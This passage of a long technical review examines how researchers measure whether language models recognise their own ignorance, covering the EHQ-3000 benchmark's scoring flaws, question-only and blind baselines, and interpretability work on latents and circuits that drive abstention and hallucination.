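- made-up documents in which a redaction mark replaces the one passage that answers the question.

Fifteen models completed the test in August 2026. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro from the analysis because its provider had cut off a third of its answers mid-sentence, leaving 14 models. Each answered every question once, without web search or intermediate reasoning. The ban on reasoning matters for the obscure facts because reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro recall many of them.

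A set of fixed rules sorts each response into one of four classes: abstention, hedged answer, unqualified correct answer, or unqualified wrong answer. If C of n responses are unqualified and correct, and W are unqualified and wrong, the first two scores are

EHQ₁ = 1 − (C + W)/n and EHQ₂ = 1 − W/n.

EHQ₁ measures restraint, and EHQ₂ measures how often a model avoids a flat falsehood. For the third score, the researchers asked each model in a separate turn how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They sorted the unqualified answers into ten bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

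EHQ₃ = 1 − Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy − confidence|.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

EHQ = 0.30 EHQ₁ + 0.45 EHQ₂ + 0.25 EHQ₃.

| Model | EHQ₁ | EHQ₂ | EHQ₃ | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
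| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Nova Pro | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Nova Micro | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Models differed most on invented entities, where scores ran from 0.11 to 0.93. They differed least on the redacted documents (0.38 to 0.76), which had the highest average, 0.68. Obscure facts had the lowest average, 0.40. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs from the same family, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

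The sorting rules make many mistakes. Two people independently classified 560 of the responses and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules' kappa with the final human labels was only 0.41, or 0.67 when responses were sorted only by whether the model held back. The rules underestimated both EHQ₁ and EHQ₂ by about 0.14 on average, mostly because they missed hedges. The ranking of the models was more reliable, as no model moved more than three places when human labels were used.

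### Correct answers to "unknown" questions

The benchmark counts all 3,000 items as unknown to every model, but 23.6% of responses to the obscure questions and 4.8% of responses to the post-cutoff questions were unqualified correct answers. The sorting rules probably didn't inflate these figures by much. The rate of correct answers is the difference between the two scores (EHQ₂ − EHQ₁ = C/n), so it would be badly off only if the errors in the scores were very different, and in the human check they were nearly equal.

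The 23.6% also only approximates the share of obscure facts that the models knew, because it includes lucky guesses and misses facts that a model knew but hedged on or declined to give. Şenol and colleagues describe their obscure facts as hard to access and don't guarantee that a model lacks them.

A correct answer still lowers EHQ₁ as much as a false one. A model with perfect self-knowledge that knows 213 of the 3,000 answers, the number that the two rates above imply, would give all 213 with full confidence and abstain on the rest. Its EHQ₁ would be 1 − 213/3000 = 0.929, its other two scores would be 1, and its total would be 0.979. A second model that knows the same 213 facts but gives only one of them and declines the other 2,999 questions would get a total of 0.9999.

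A model that declines every question gets perfect scores on EHQ₁ and EHQ₂. Şenol and colleagues point out that EHQ₃, and therefore the total, is then undefined, but one correct answer is enough to make both defined, as with the second model.

The real results show a similar effect. Claude 4.5 Haiku beats Claude 5 Sonnet on both restraint scores, but the published scores imply that about 39% of Sonnet's unqualified answers were correct, compared with about 20% of Haiku's. Sonnet answered more often and was right more often when it did, as expected of a model that knows more. It comes first overall only because of its much better EHQ₃. The data don't show that Haiku is the better judge of its own ignorance, even though its restraint scores are better.

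### Why scores on three kinds of question rise together

Across the 14 models, scores on invented and post-cutoff items correlate at 0.95, scores on invented and obscure items at 0.91, and scores on post-cutoff and obscure items at 0.82. Scores on redacted documents have no clear correlation with any of these three (−0.21 to 0.02). Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented items and first on redacted documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented items and eleventh on redacted documents.

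One explanation for the correlation between categories is that some models are better at detecting when they lack a fact, whether the subject is invented, recent or obscure. The other is that some models abstain more readily. As with the abstention rates on PhantomBench, that alone would produce the correlation, even if no model could distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know how the same models respond to similar questions that they can answer. EHQ-3000 includes such questions for only one of its four categories, the redacted documents, as Şenol and colleagues acknowledge. They restored the missing passage in 259 of these documents. In 95.8% of the paired cases, a model withheld an answer when the passage was missing and answered correctly when it was there. This shows that the models were selective, but only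 about what a document contains.

Some of the evidence favours a general readiness to decline as the explanation. In HalluLens, the models that accepted the fewest invented names also tended to refuse the most questions that Wikipedia can answer. In EHQ-3000, four Claude models score between 0.78 and 0.81 and the next model scores 0.59, so the correlations partly reflect a difference between one company's models and everyone else's. That company's training policy on when to decline could produce much of the gap. The sorting rules also underestimated the other models' restraint more than the Claude models', which widens the gap.

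The redacted documents are some evidence that readiness to doubt is not completely general, since a model that was cautious about everything should have done well on them too. But the models held back on 96.6% of the 259 paired documents, so caution could make little difference, and with 14 models the data are compatible with correlations of up to about 0.4. Readiness to doubt unfamiliar subjects in particular would fit the whole pattern, because invented, obscure and recent subjects are all unfamiliar, while a redaction mark is easy to see.

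### Labels measured by asking the model

Researchers can test whether a model knows something, rather than assume it doesn't, by asking it in several ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for questions that a model has answered wrongly. They ask again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds information. If any attempt gives the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses doubt, they call it uncertainty. If every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation.

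They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with two sets of factual questions. With ten wordings per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were uncertainty. An instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised uncertainty to 32%, but hardly changed the share of semantic illusions. If a researcher had labelled every wrong first answer "unknown", the model could have got more than 60% of those items right on another attempt.

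"Could get right" is a generous standard, though. In the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of 30 wordings produced the correct answer. Some of that may be luck. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

and in 30 attempts it is about 0.79. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its guesses, so the true figures would be lower. But a question with few plausible answers can easily look known under this rule. The four-wording rule of Calderon and colleagues is much stricter. A fact that a model produces in one attempt out of six is accessible by the first standard and not known by the second.

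The two studies also seem to disagree about whether wording matters. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues compared how scores were distributed over many facts under two phrasings, and found no significant difference. But rewording could help on some questions and hurt on as many others, which would leave the distribution the same while changing the individual labels that a test set depends on.

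The label "confabulation" is always provisional, because another wording of the question might bring out the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much the model can't reach. They found that labels based on about ten wordings agreed well with labels based on all 30 (kappa of about 0.8), which makes the test cheap enough for routine use. Even Calderon and colleagues' much larger procedure costs only about $500 for a leading model.

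Few researchers have used such a test before concluding that a model needs new knowledge. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 14 of the papers concluded that fixing the errors required new knowledge, from outside sources or retraining, but about ten of those had never tested whether the errors went away under another phrasing, instruction or sampling setting. Of the 31 papers that the researchers followed through every step of the audit, about half had tested for this. The researchers also surveyed 24 authors, and 19 picked whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it as a key way to classify hallucinations.

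### Errors in marking the answers

Measured labels depend on a person, or more often a program, judging whether each answer is correct. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) checked how well programs do this. They took 300 questions from three common datasets, collected answers from three small open models, and had a person label all 900 answers. A second person labelled 300 of them and mostly agreed (kappa 0.81).

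Benchmarks often fail to distinguish two rules for deciding whether an answer is a hallucination. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. The rules give different results when a model gives the right answer and adds something true that isn't in the reference. If the reference says only "Paris", then "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is a hallucination by the first rule and correct by the second.

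The human labels followed the second rule. When GPT-5.4 judged Mistral 7B's 300 answers under the first, it wrongly marked 144 of them as hallucinations and missed none, which put its agreement with the human at chance level (kappa 0.02). Under the second rule, it wrongly marked 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations, and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well under both, so a judge's general ability doesn't determine how it interprets an ambiguous instruction. ROUGE-L, an older method that counts overlapping words, mostly erred by passing false answers.

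In a test set of known and unknown facts, each correct answer marked wrong causes a known fact to be labeled "unknown". These errors fall systematically on answers with extra detail. When the researchers removed the extra material, the share of correct answers that the judge marked as hallucinations fell from 53% to 23%. A detector trained on such labels could score well partly by predicting which questions lead a model to elaborate. Asking the model is still better than assuming what it knows, but only if the marking rule matches the label's intended meaning and someone has checked a sample by hand.

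## How much the wording of a question gives away without the model

Suppose researchers ask a model several thousand questions, grade the answers, and train a classifier to predict from the text of each question whether the model got it wrong. The classifier never receives the model's activations or output. If it still reaches an AUROC of 0.80, then a probe that reaches 0.85 on the same questions adds little to what can be learned from the question text and the grades.

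Such a classifier is a question-only baseline. Its training labels come from the model's past answers, so its predictions are specific to that model. But anyone with the same record of right and wrong answers could make those predictions without access to the model, so the part of a detector's score that the baseline can match is not evidence of self-knowledge. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built baselines of this kind for 41 language models, some using only n-grams, which are short sequences of adjacent words or characters.

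### Cues in the wording

Topic is often the strongest cue. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on questions from ParaRel, a collection of facts in 31 topic groups. In many groups the model got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so a classifier that recognises a question's topic can predict for most questions whether the model answered correctly.

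The type of question matters too, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those whose answer is a number.

Faulty answer keys create another cue. For ParaRel's question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, the key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have incomplete keys, a classifier can learn to predict that answers to such questions will be marked wrong. It will then predict the marks well, even though the errors are in the key.

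Dates also give away a lot. The answer to "How old is Barack Obama?" changes every year, and in a test built from post-cutoff events, the year in a question may reveal which half of the test the question belongs to.

Invented names can differ from real ones in sound and length. Rare or new names usually split into more tokens, so token count alone may partly separate the two groups. Galeone and colleagues separated real from invented entities perfectly, but they used invented names such as Norlandia, which they describe as "clearly non-existent by name". For a later test, they distinguished names that sound made up, such as Karvistan, from items such as the Treaty of Valmora, which they thought only world knowledge would reveal as invented. Valmora also sounds fairly made up, so a question-only baseline would be a better check than the researchers' judgment of how names sound.

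Removing these cues one by one is slow, and some will escape notice. Seo and colleagues therefore tried to measure their total effect.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

After a model reads a question, its activations contain information about the question, such as its topic and type, and information about the model, such as whether it has stored the answer. Seo and colleagues call the first part s_Q and the second s_M. They want to know how much of a probe's score comes from s_M, and they estimate it in four steps:

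1. Ask Llama 3 8B each question and mark its answer right or wrong.
2. Record the model's activations s (4,096 numbers) at the point where the answer begins, and train a small three-layer network to predict the mark. Call its test score A(s).
3. Give the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Train a second network of the same design to predict Llama's marks from those numbers, s′. Its test score A(s′) is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE.
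4. Subtract the second score from the first.

In symbols,

A(s_M) ≈ A(s) − A(s′).

The encoder, sBERT, has only 22.7 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. Seo and colleagues assume that it can tell a history question from a science question but is too small to hold much factual knowledge. If so, whatever it predicts about Llama's errors should come from the question.

Scores are AUROC out of 100, so guessing scores 50. On ParaRel, the probe on Llama's activations scored 88.76, while sBERT's embeddings alone scored 82.61, a difference of 6.15. An encoder with no access to Llama could therefore account for 32.61 of the probe's 38.76 points above chance, or 84%. The probe's score alone is not strong evidence that the model registers what it knows.

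In that test, the training and test questions came from the same 15 topics. Seo and colleagues then tested on the other 16 topics, so a classifier could no longer use the pass rates it had learned for each topic. The text-only score fell to 57.55 and the probe's to 70.34, a difference of 12.79. The researchers made similar changes to three other datasets.

| Test set | Probe on Llama | Text alone | Difference |
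|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel, separate topics | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions, separate topics | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 |
| HotpotQA | 80.58 | 70.14 | 10.44 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 |
| Explain | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain, separate topics | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

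The table recalculates two differences because the published figures conflict. The paper gives a difference of 8.54 for the full Mintaka set, which doesn't match its own scores. It also lists two text-only scores for HotpotQA. The lower one, 68.37, is identical to the score for a different dataset, so the table uses the higher one.

An encoder that sees only the question text does much better than chance on all four original datasets. Every question in Explain is "Please give me an explanation about" followed by a name, so the encoder must be using the names. Explain is the exception to the general pattern, since its difference shrinks when the topics are separate.

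A simpler signal also worked better than the probe on new topics. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its likeliest first tokens. On the original ParaRel, this measure of confidence scored 69.23, nearly 20 points below the probe. When the training and test questions covered separate topics, it scored 73.12, higher than the probe. Much of the probe's earlier lead evidently came from being tested on topics that were also in its training data.

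### What the subtraction can get wrong

The subtraction assumes that the two signals' AUROC contributions add up, but they generally don't. For example, two perfect signals each score 100 alone and still score 100 together, so the subtraction would give the model's signal no credit.

This affects the comparison between the two versions of ParaRel. Suppose, for illustration, that the question-side and model-side signals are independent and that each follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve below which a share equal to the AUROC lies. The best combination of the two signals then satisfies

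z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model).

With Seo and colleagues' scores for ParaRel, the model-side signal alone would have an AUROC of about 78 in the original test and 69 with separate topics. Subtraction gives the opposite order, with differences of 6.15 and 12.79. The first calculation gives a weaker model-side signal after the changes in all four datasets. Real signals may not behave as that calculation assumes, but the example shows that a larger difference need not mean a stronger signal. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes make more use of model-side information once the shortcuts are gone, but the difference may grow only because a text-only score of 57.55 leaves more room for improvement than one of 82.61.

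They present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a way of dividing credit for a result among several factors. With two factors, the full Shapley value for the model's information is the average of what it adds to the question's information and what it contributes alone. AQE measures only the first, since nobody can isolate the model's information to measure the second. Any information the two share therefore counts entirely as the question's.

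Popularity is the most important example of shared information. A sentence encoder also learned from text, so its numbers for Albert Einstein may differ from those for a forgotten physicist in ways that reflect fame. Fame is evidence about what a model knows. If Llama's activations reflect how often a name appeared in its training data, that is information about Llama, and the subtraction removes too much by discarding the part that the encoder also captures.

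The subtraction can also remove too little. A small encoder may miss cues in the wording that Llama's own activations capture, and the difference will then include those cues as if they were self-knowledge. Familiarity can also remain after the subtraction because it varies between models, as it did for Brzezinka's Polish names. A positive difference could therefore come from one model's own familiarity with names, without any signal that a specific fact is missing.

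A stronger encoder can even make the difference negative. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple internal probe with a classifier that received only a question's embedding from a large OpenAI encoder. Both were trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. On new questions from the same set, the text-only classifier scored higher for five of the six models; for Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.852 and the probe 0.804. A model can't have a negative amount of self-knowledge, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure it here. The comparison also somewhat favours the text-only classifier, because it was a fitted logistic regression, while the internal probe was just the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers.

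The order reversed when Cencerrado and colleagues tested both methods on new kinds of question, about the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people, and Olympic gold medals. The internal probe beat the text-only classifier in 17 of the 18 comparisons, often by more than 0.10. This is better evidence of a signal inside the model than a high score on TriviaQA, because what the text-only classifier learned about trivia largely failed to transfer. The signal could still be familiarity. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest probe scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whom any model would both recognise and know about.

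### Another model as the baseline

A second language model is a more demanding baseline than a sentence encoder because it has knowledge of its own. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

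Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted Llama would be right would do about as well as either model. If neither model predicted much from the question, their tie can't show that Llama lacks special access to its own knowledge.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe predicted either the same model's errors or another model's. They scored the probes by AUROC, which doesn't reward always guessing the same answer. For two of the three models, probes on another model's activations predicted errors on full sets of factual questions as well as probes on the model's own activations did.

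Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference between the probes. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Gemma's activations predict that Gemma will fail, they usually predict that Llama will fail too. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, self-probes did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across the three models in a version of the test that added a larger outside model. They found no advantage on mathematics.

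This is the best evidence in this group of studies that activations contain information specific to one model's answers. The selection handicaps the outside probe, because any information it has about its own model's success is misleading when the two models disagree. But that handicap exists only if activations carry model-specific information.

It is less clear what the information consists of. Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, and trained probes on the same models' activations for those sentences. These probes recovered 54% of the original above-chance score on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. The sentences left out most of the wording that specifies which fact the model needs, although a noun such as "director" can still hint at it. Recognizing the subject could be enough to produce these scores, whereas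 checking for one missing fact would require the rest of the question.

### SelfAware and labels that fit every model

Some test sets label their questions without using any information about the model being tested. The best known is SelfAware, which Yin, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. These include questions about personal taste, philosophy, the distant future and matters without scientific consensus. For comparison, they added 2,337 answerable questions from existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

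Seo and colleagues argue that SelfAware doesn't test self-awareness. SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for a person or a model of any size, regardless of what they know about mountains. Telling such questions apart from factual ones is a matter of reading comprehension. A classifier could in principle get every label right without interacting with the model being tested, since the labels are the same for every model.

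The objection is correct if self-knowledge means knowing which facts one knows. Most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions don't ask for a fact that a model could lack. On the answerable questions, a model that correctly says it doesn't know an obscure answer is scored as wrong.

SelfAware still tests something useful, because a chatbot that gives a definite answer to a question with no settled answer misleads its user, however much it knows. Yin and colleagues tested whether models recognise such questions, and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) summarises their finding as a clear gap between models and people. The dataset's answerable questions are also similar to its unanswerable ones, which reduces the topic cue that many later datasets leave in place.

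A fair test still needs SelfAware's answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) follows earlier work in reporting only how often a model refuses the unanswerable ones. Like the restraint scores in EHQ-3000, this measure rewards a model for refusing everything.

Tests built from invented names have the same labels for every model. A classifier may be able to learn those labels from the names' spelling alone, so researchers who report a high detection score on these tests should also report a question-only baseline.

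### Blind baselines in membership inference

Researchers have already encountered this problem in a related field, membership inference, where the task is to decide whether a particular text was in a model's training data. This matters for privacy and copyright. Evaluating a membership inference method, called an attack, requires texts from the training data and comparable texts from outside it.

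In 2023, Weijia Shi and others built WikiMIA, a widely used test set. They labeled Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as seen and pages from after the start of 2023 as unseen. The dates make the labels reliable for models trained in between, but also make the two groups easy to tell apart.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easy it can be to tell texts a model saw in training from unseen texts without using the model. They allowed each method to flag 5% of the unseen texts by mistake and measured what share of the seen texts it found. The best published attack, which used the model, found 43.2%. Without the model, a rule that checked only whether a text mentioned dates from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words appear in a text found 94.7%.

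Classifiers that did not use the model beat the best reported attacks on all eight test sets examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove the differences between seen and unseen texts. In one set, the seen and unseen texts were scientific papers from consecutive months, February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command in the paper template of a conference with a March deadline. In another, both groups were books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added them to its site at different times. Between those times, the site changed the ending of its web links from ".htm" to ".html", and a classifier could use such details to tell the groups apart.

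Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner test, *CheckMIABench*, using models whose developers had published both the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, texts used in training just before a copy was saved differ only by chance from those used just after. Blind classifiers scored 0.49 to 0.51 on this test. None of the six published attacks did significantly better than chance on the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

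Models do contain traces of their training text. Wang and colleagues point to more compute-intensive attacks, which require training many reference models and do succeed. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched seen and unseen texts on word frequencies and total token count, and on date and quality where possible. A blind classifier averaged 0.50, while the best attacks averaged 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed attack scores by as much as 0.42.

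*FiMMIA* (2025) still found severe differences between seen and unseen examples in most of the recent benchmarks it checked, and it treats the blind score as a minimum that an attack must beat. Research on hallucination has a similar problem with answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple comparison of answer texts scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark, without using the model. In the version tested, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. On two datasets where models wrote their own answers, the text comparison scored only about 0.50. The best probes still reached 0.91 on one of these datasets, but on the other all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

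In membership inference, a random draw can decide which texts a model sees, so a good test should bring the blind score down to 0.50. The facts a model knows aren't chosen at random in this way. Models know more about famous people than about obscure ones, and more about some topics than others, so a question-only baseline will beat chance on almost any natural set of questions. A test set isn't faulty just because the baseline scores 0.70 on it, but a detector that scores 0.75 on the same questions is only slightly better than the baseline.

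## Signals inside models that separate known names from unknown ones

A question-only baseline shows how much of a detector's score the wording can explain. To find out where the rest comes from, researchers have looked in models' activations for signals that differ between known and unknown names, and have changed those signals to see whether the model then abstains. Much of this work follows Ferrando and colleagues, who found such signals in 2024 and suggested that models might have a form of self-knowledge.

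### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if at least two answers were right and as unknown if none were. They acknowledge that some of these labels are wrong, because a model can guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or know an entity but miss the few attributes they asked about.

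They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many components that are each active only rarely. Researchers call each component a latent. If x is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ(x) dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the direction of latent j, aⱼ(x) is its value at that token, and b is a constant. Most of the values are zero. A latent fires on a token if its value there is above zero.

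Ferrando and colleagues recorded which latents fired on the last token of each name. For each latent, they calculated how well it picked out unknown entities:

score = (share of unknown entities on which it fires) − (share of known entities on which it fires).

They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, then chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four, so a latent that worked only for basketball players would have ranked low. They chose a known-entity latent the same way, with the two shares reversed. The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent fires on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-entity latent fires on "20 Angry Men".

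This procedure can't distinguish a signal of missing facts from a signal of unfamiliarity. If a model gets everything about an entity wrong, probably few texts mention it, so a latent that responded only to familiarity would also get a high score.

Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of "12 Angry Men" can't reflect the words "was directed by", which come later. Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents at this kind of position, before the model had reached the words that specify which fact is needed. A latent there can carry information about the entity as a whole, but it can't indicate that the model lacks one particular fact about someone famous.

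### Checks for novelty

Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The songs are real, so the result doesn't depend on how researchers invent names.

| Share of songs on which it fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity latent did not activate on nearly half of the songs. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the songs may have been in the training data. A new song can also have an old title, or one made of common words. If the latent responds to the title rather than to missing facts about the song, it would often fail to activate in such cases.

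They also considered whether the latents might only track how predictable each token is. This could produce the same pattern, because the words of a famous title are easier to predict than those of an unknown one. On a large sample of web text, the correlations between the latents' values and the probability the model gave each token were at most 0.067, which they called negligible.

For latents that fire so rarely, however, even a strong relationship would produce a small correlation. Suppose a latent is simply on or off and fires on a share *p* of tokens. Let δ be the difference in average probability between the tokens where it fires and the others, in standard deviations. The correlation is then

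r = δ √(p(1 − p)).

The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6% of tokens and has a correlation of 0.067, which gives a δ of about 0.87. That would be a large difference, but the estimate is rough because the published correlations use the latent's strength, not just whether it is on. The model's unknown-entity latent had a correlation of zero, which is better evidence for the researchers' view, though they also noticed that unknown-entity latents tend to fire on less predictable tokens. Ruling out predictability would still not rule out familiarity, because predictability is only one kind of novelty.

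### Steering a model into abstaining

Finding that a latent differs between two groups of names doesn't show that it affects the model's answers. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations as the model runs:

x → x + α dⱼ.

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and set α to about twice the usual length of the activation vector. Without steering, the model abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it abstain on nearly all of them, for every type of entity, and also made it abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced abstention overall and led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it declined to discuss without steering.

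Altering the model's weights so that no layer could produce output along the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced abstention. The results in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker, and adding the known-entity direction in that model didn't reduce abstention.

The researchers had found these latents in the base model, the version not yet trained to act as a chatbot. Chat training therefore seems to have taught the model to use a signal it already had. Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to the name when the researchers add the unknown-entity direction, even if the name is well known. An unfamiliar name could thus make facts harder to retrieve, even if the model has stored them.

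In a separate analysis, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They excluded questions on which the chat model abstained and recorded its activations after it had processed the whole question. The best latent in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, this latent fires on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". This analysis is closer to a test of missing knowledge, because each label records whether a particular answer was right and the model has processed the full question. But many of the wrong answers presumably concern unknown entities, so a signal of familiarity could also score above the chance level of 0.5.

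### Claude's default refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude has a circuit, or group of connected features, that is on by default and leads it to say it lacks the information to answer. When a question is about something Claude knows well, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so Claude declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

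The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. Anthropic reports that when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity features can still suppress the default refusal, and Claude makes up an answer. This may be what happened when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. The researchers found that several of the features that respond to Jordan's name were weakly active for Karpathy's, and that suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

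In such cases, Claude lacks the fact but answers because the name is familiar. This is the most direct evidence so far that a signal involved in abstention responds to names rather than to particular facts. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. It doesn't show how often recognizing a name causes hallucinations, or whether Claude has a separate signal for missing facts.

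### Perfect separation in Gemma 2

A signal that separates real names from invented ones is easy to find if the invented names look different. Galeone and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones. They trained a probe at each layer, testing it on one held-out question at a time. The probes' AUROC was 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards. The output of a single attention head in layer 9 also separated the two groups perfectly.

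But much of the separation was present even before the first layer, when a language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence. Galeone and colleagues measured its length as a vector and found that it tended to be shorter for invented names. Using only that length, they classified 83% of the entities correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

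At that stage, the model has not combined the tokens of a name or retrieved anything about it, so the 83% must come from which tokens the names contain. The probe at layer 5 may not use the same information, but the two sets of names differ in ways unrelated to recalling facts, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Galeone and colleagues respond to the concern about surface features by reporting that activations also separate obscure real entities from common ones. The same attention head did so with an AUROC of 0.993. But the two groups still differ in how often their names occur in the training text. Nauru appears in far less text than France, so a signal of past exposure would separate the two countries even if the model knew both capitals.

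Gemma may have known the answers in both groups. In a later test, Galeone and colleagues asked it 20 questions about obscure real subjects, including the capital of Nauru, and it answered all of them correctly without any intervention. If the obscure entities behind the 0.993 were similar, Gemma could answer both groups of questions, and the head was separating them by how familiar the entities were rather than by whether Gemma knew the answers.

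Steering a model with directions that separate real from invented entities gave mixed results. A direction calculated from the activations increased made-up answers, while one built from the model's output vocabulary reduced them from about 70% to about 40% on questions about invented entities.

### Familiarity as a matter of degree

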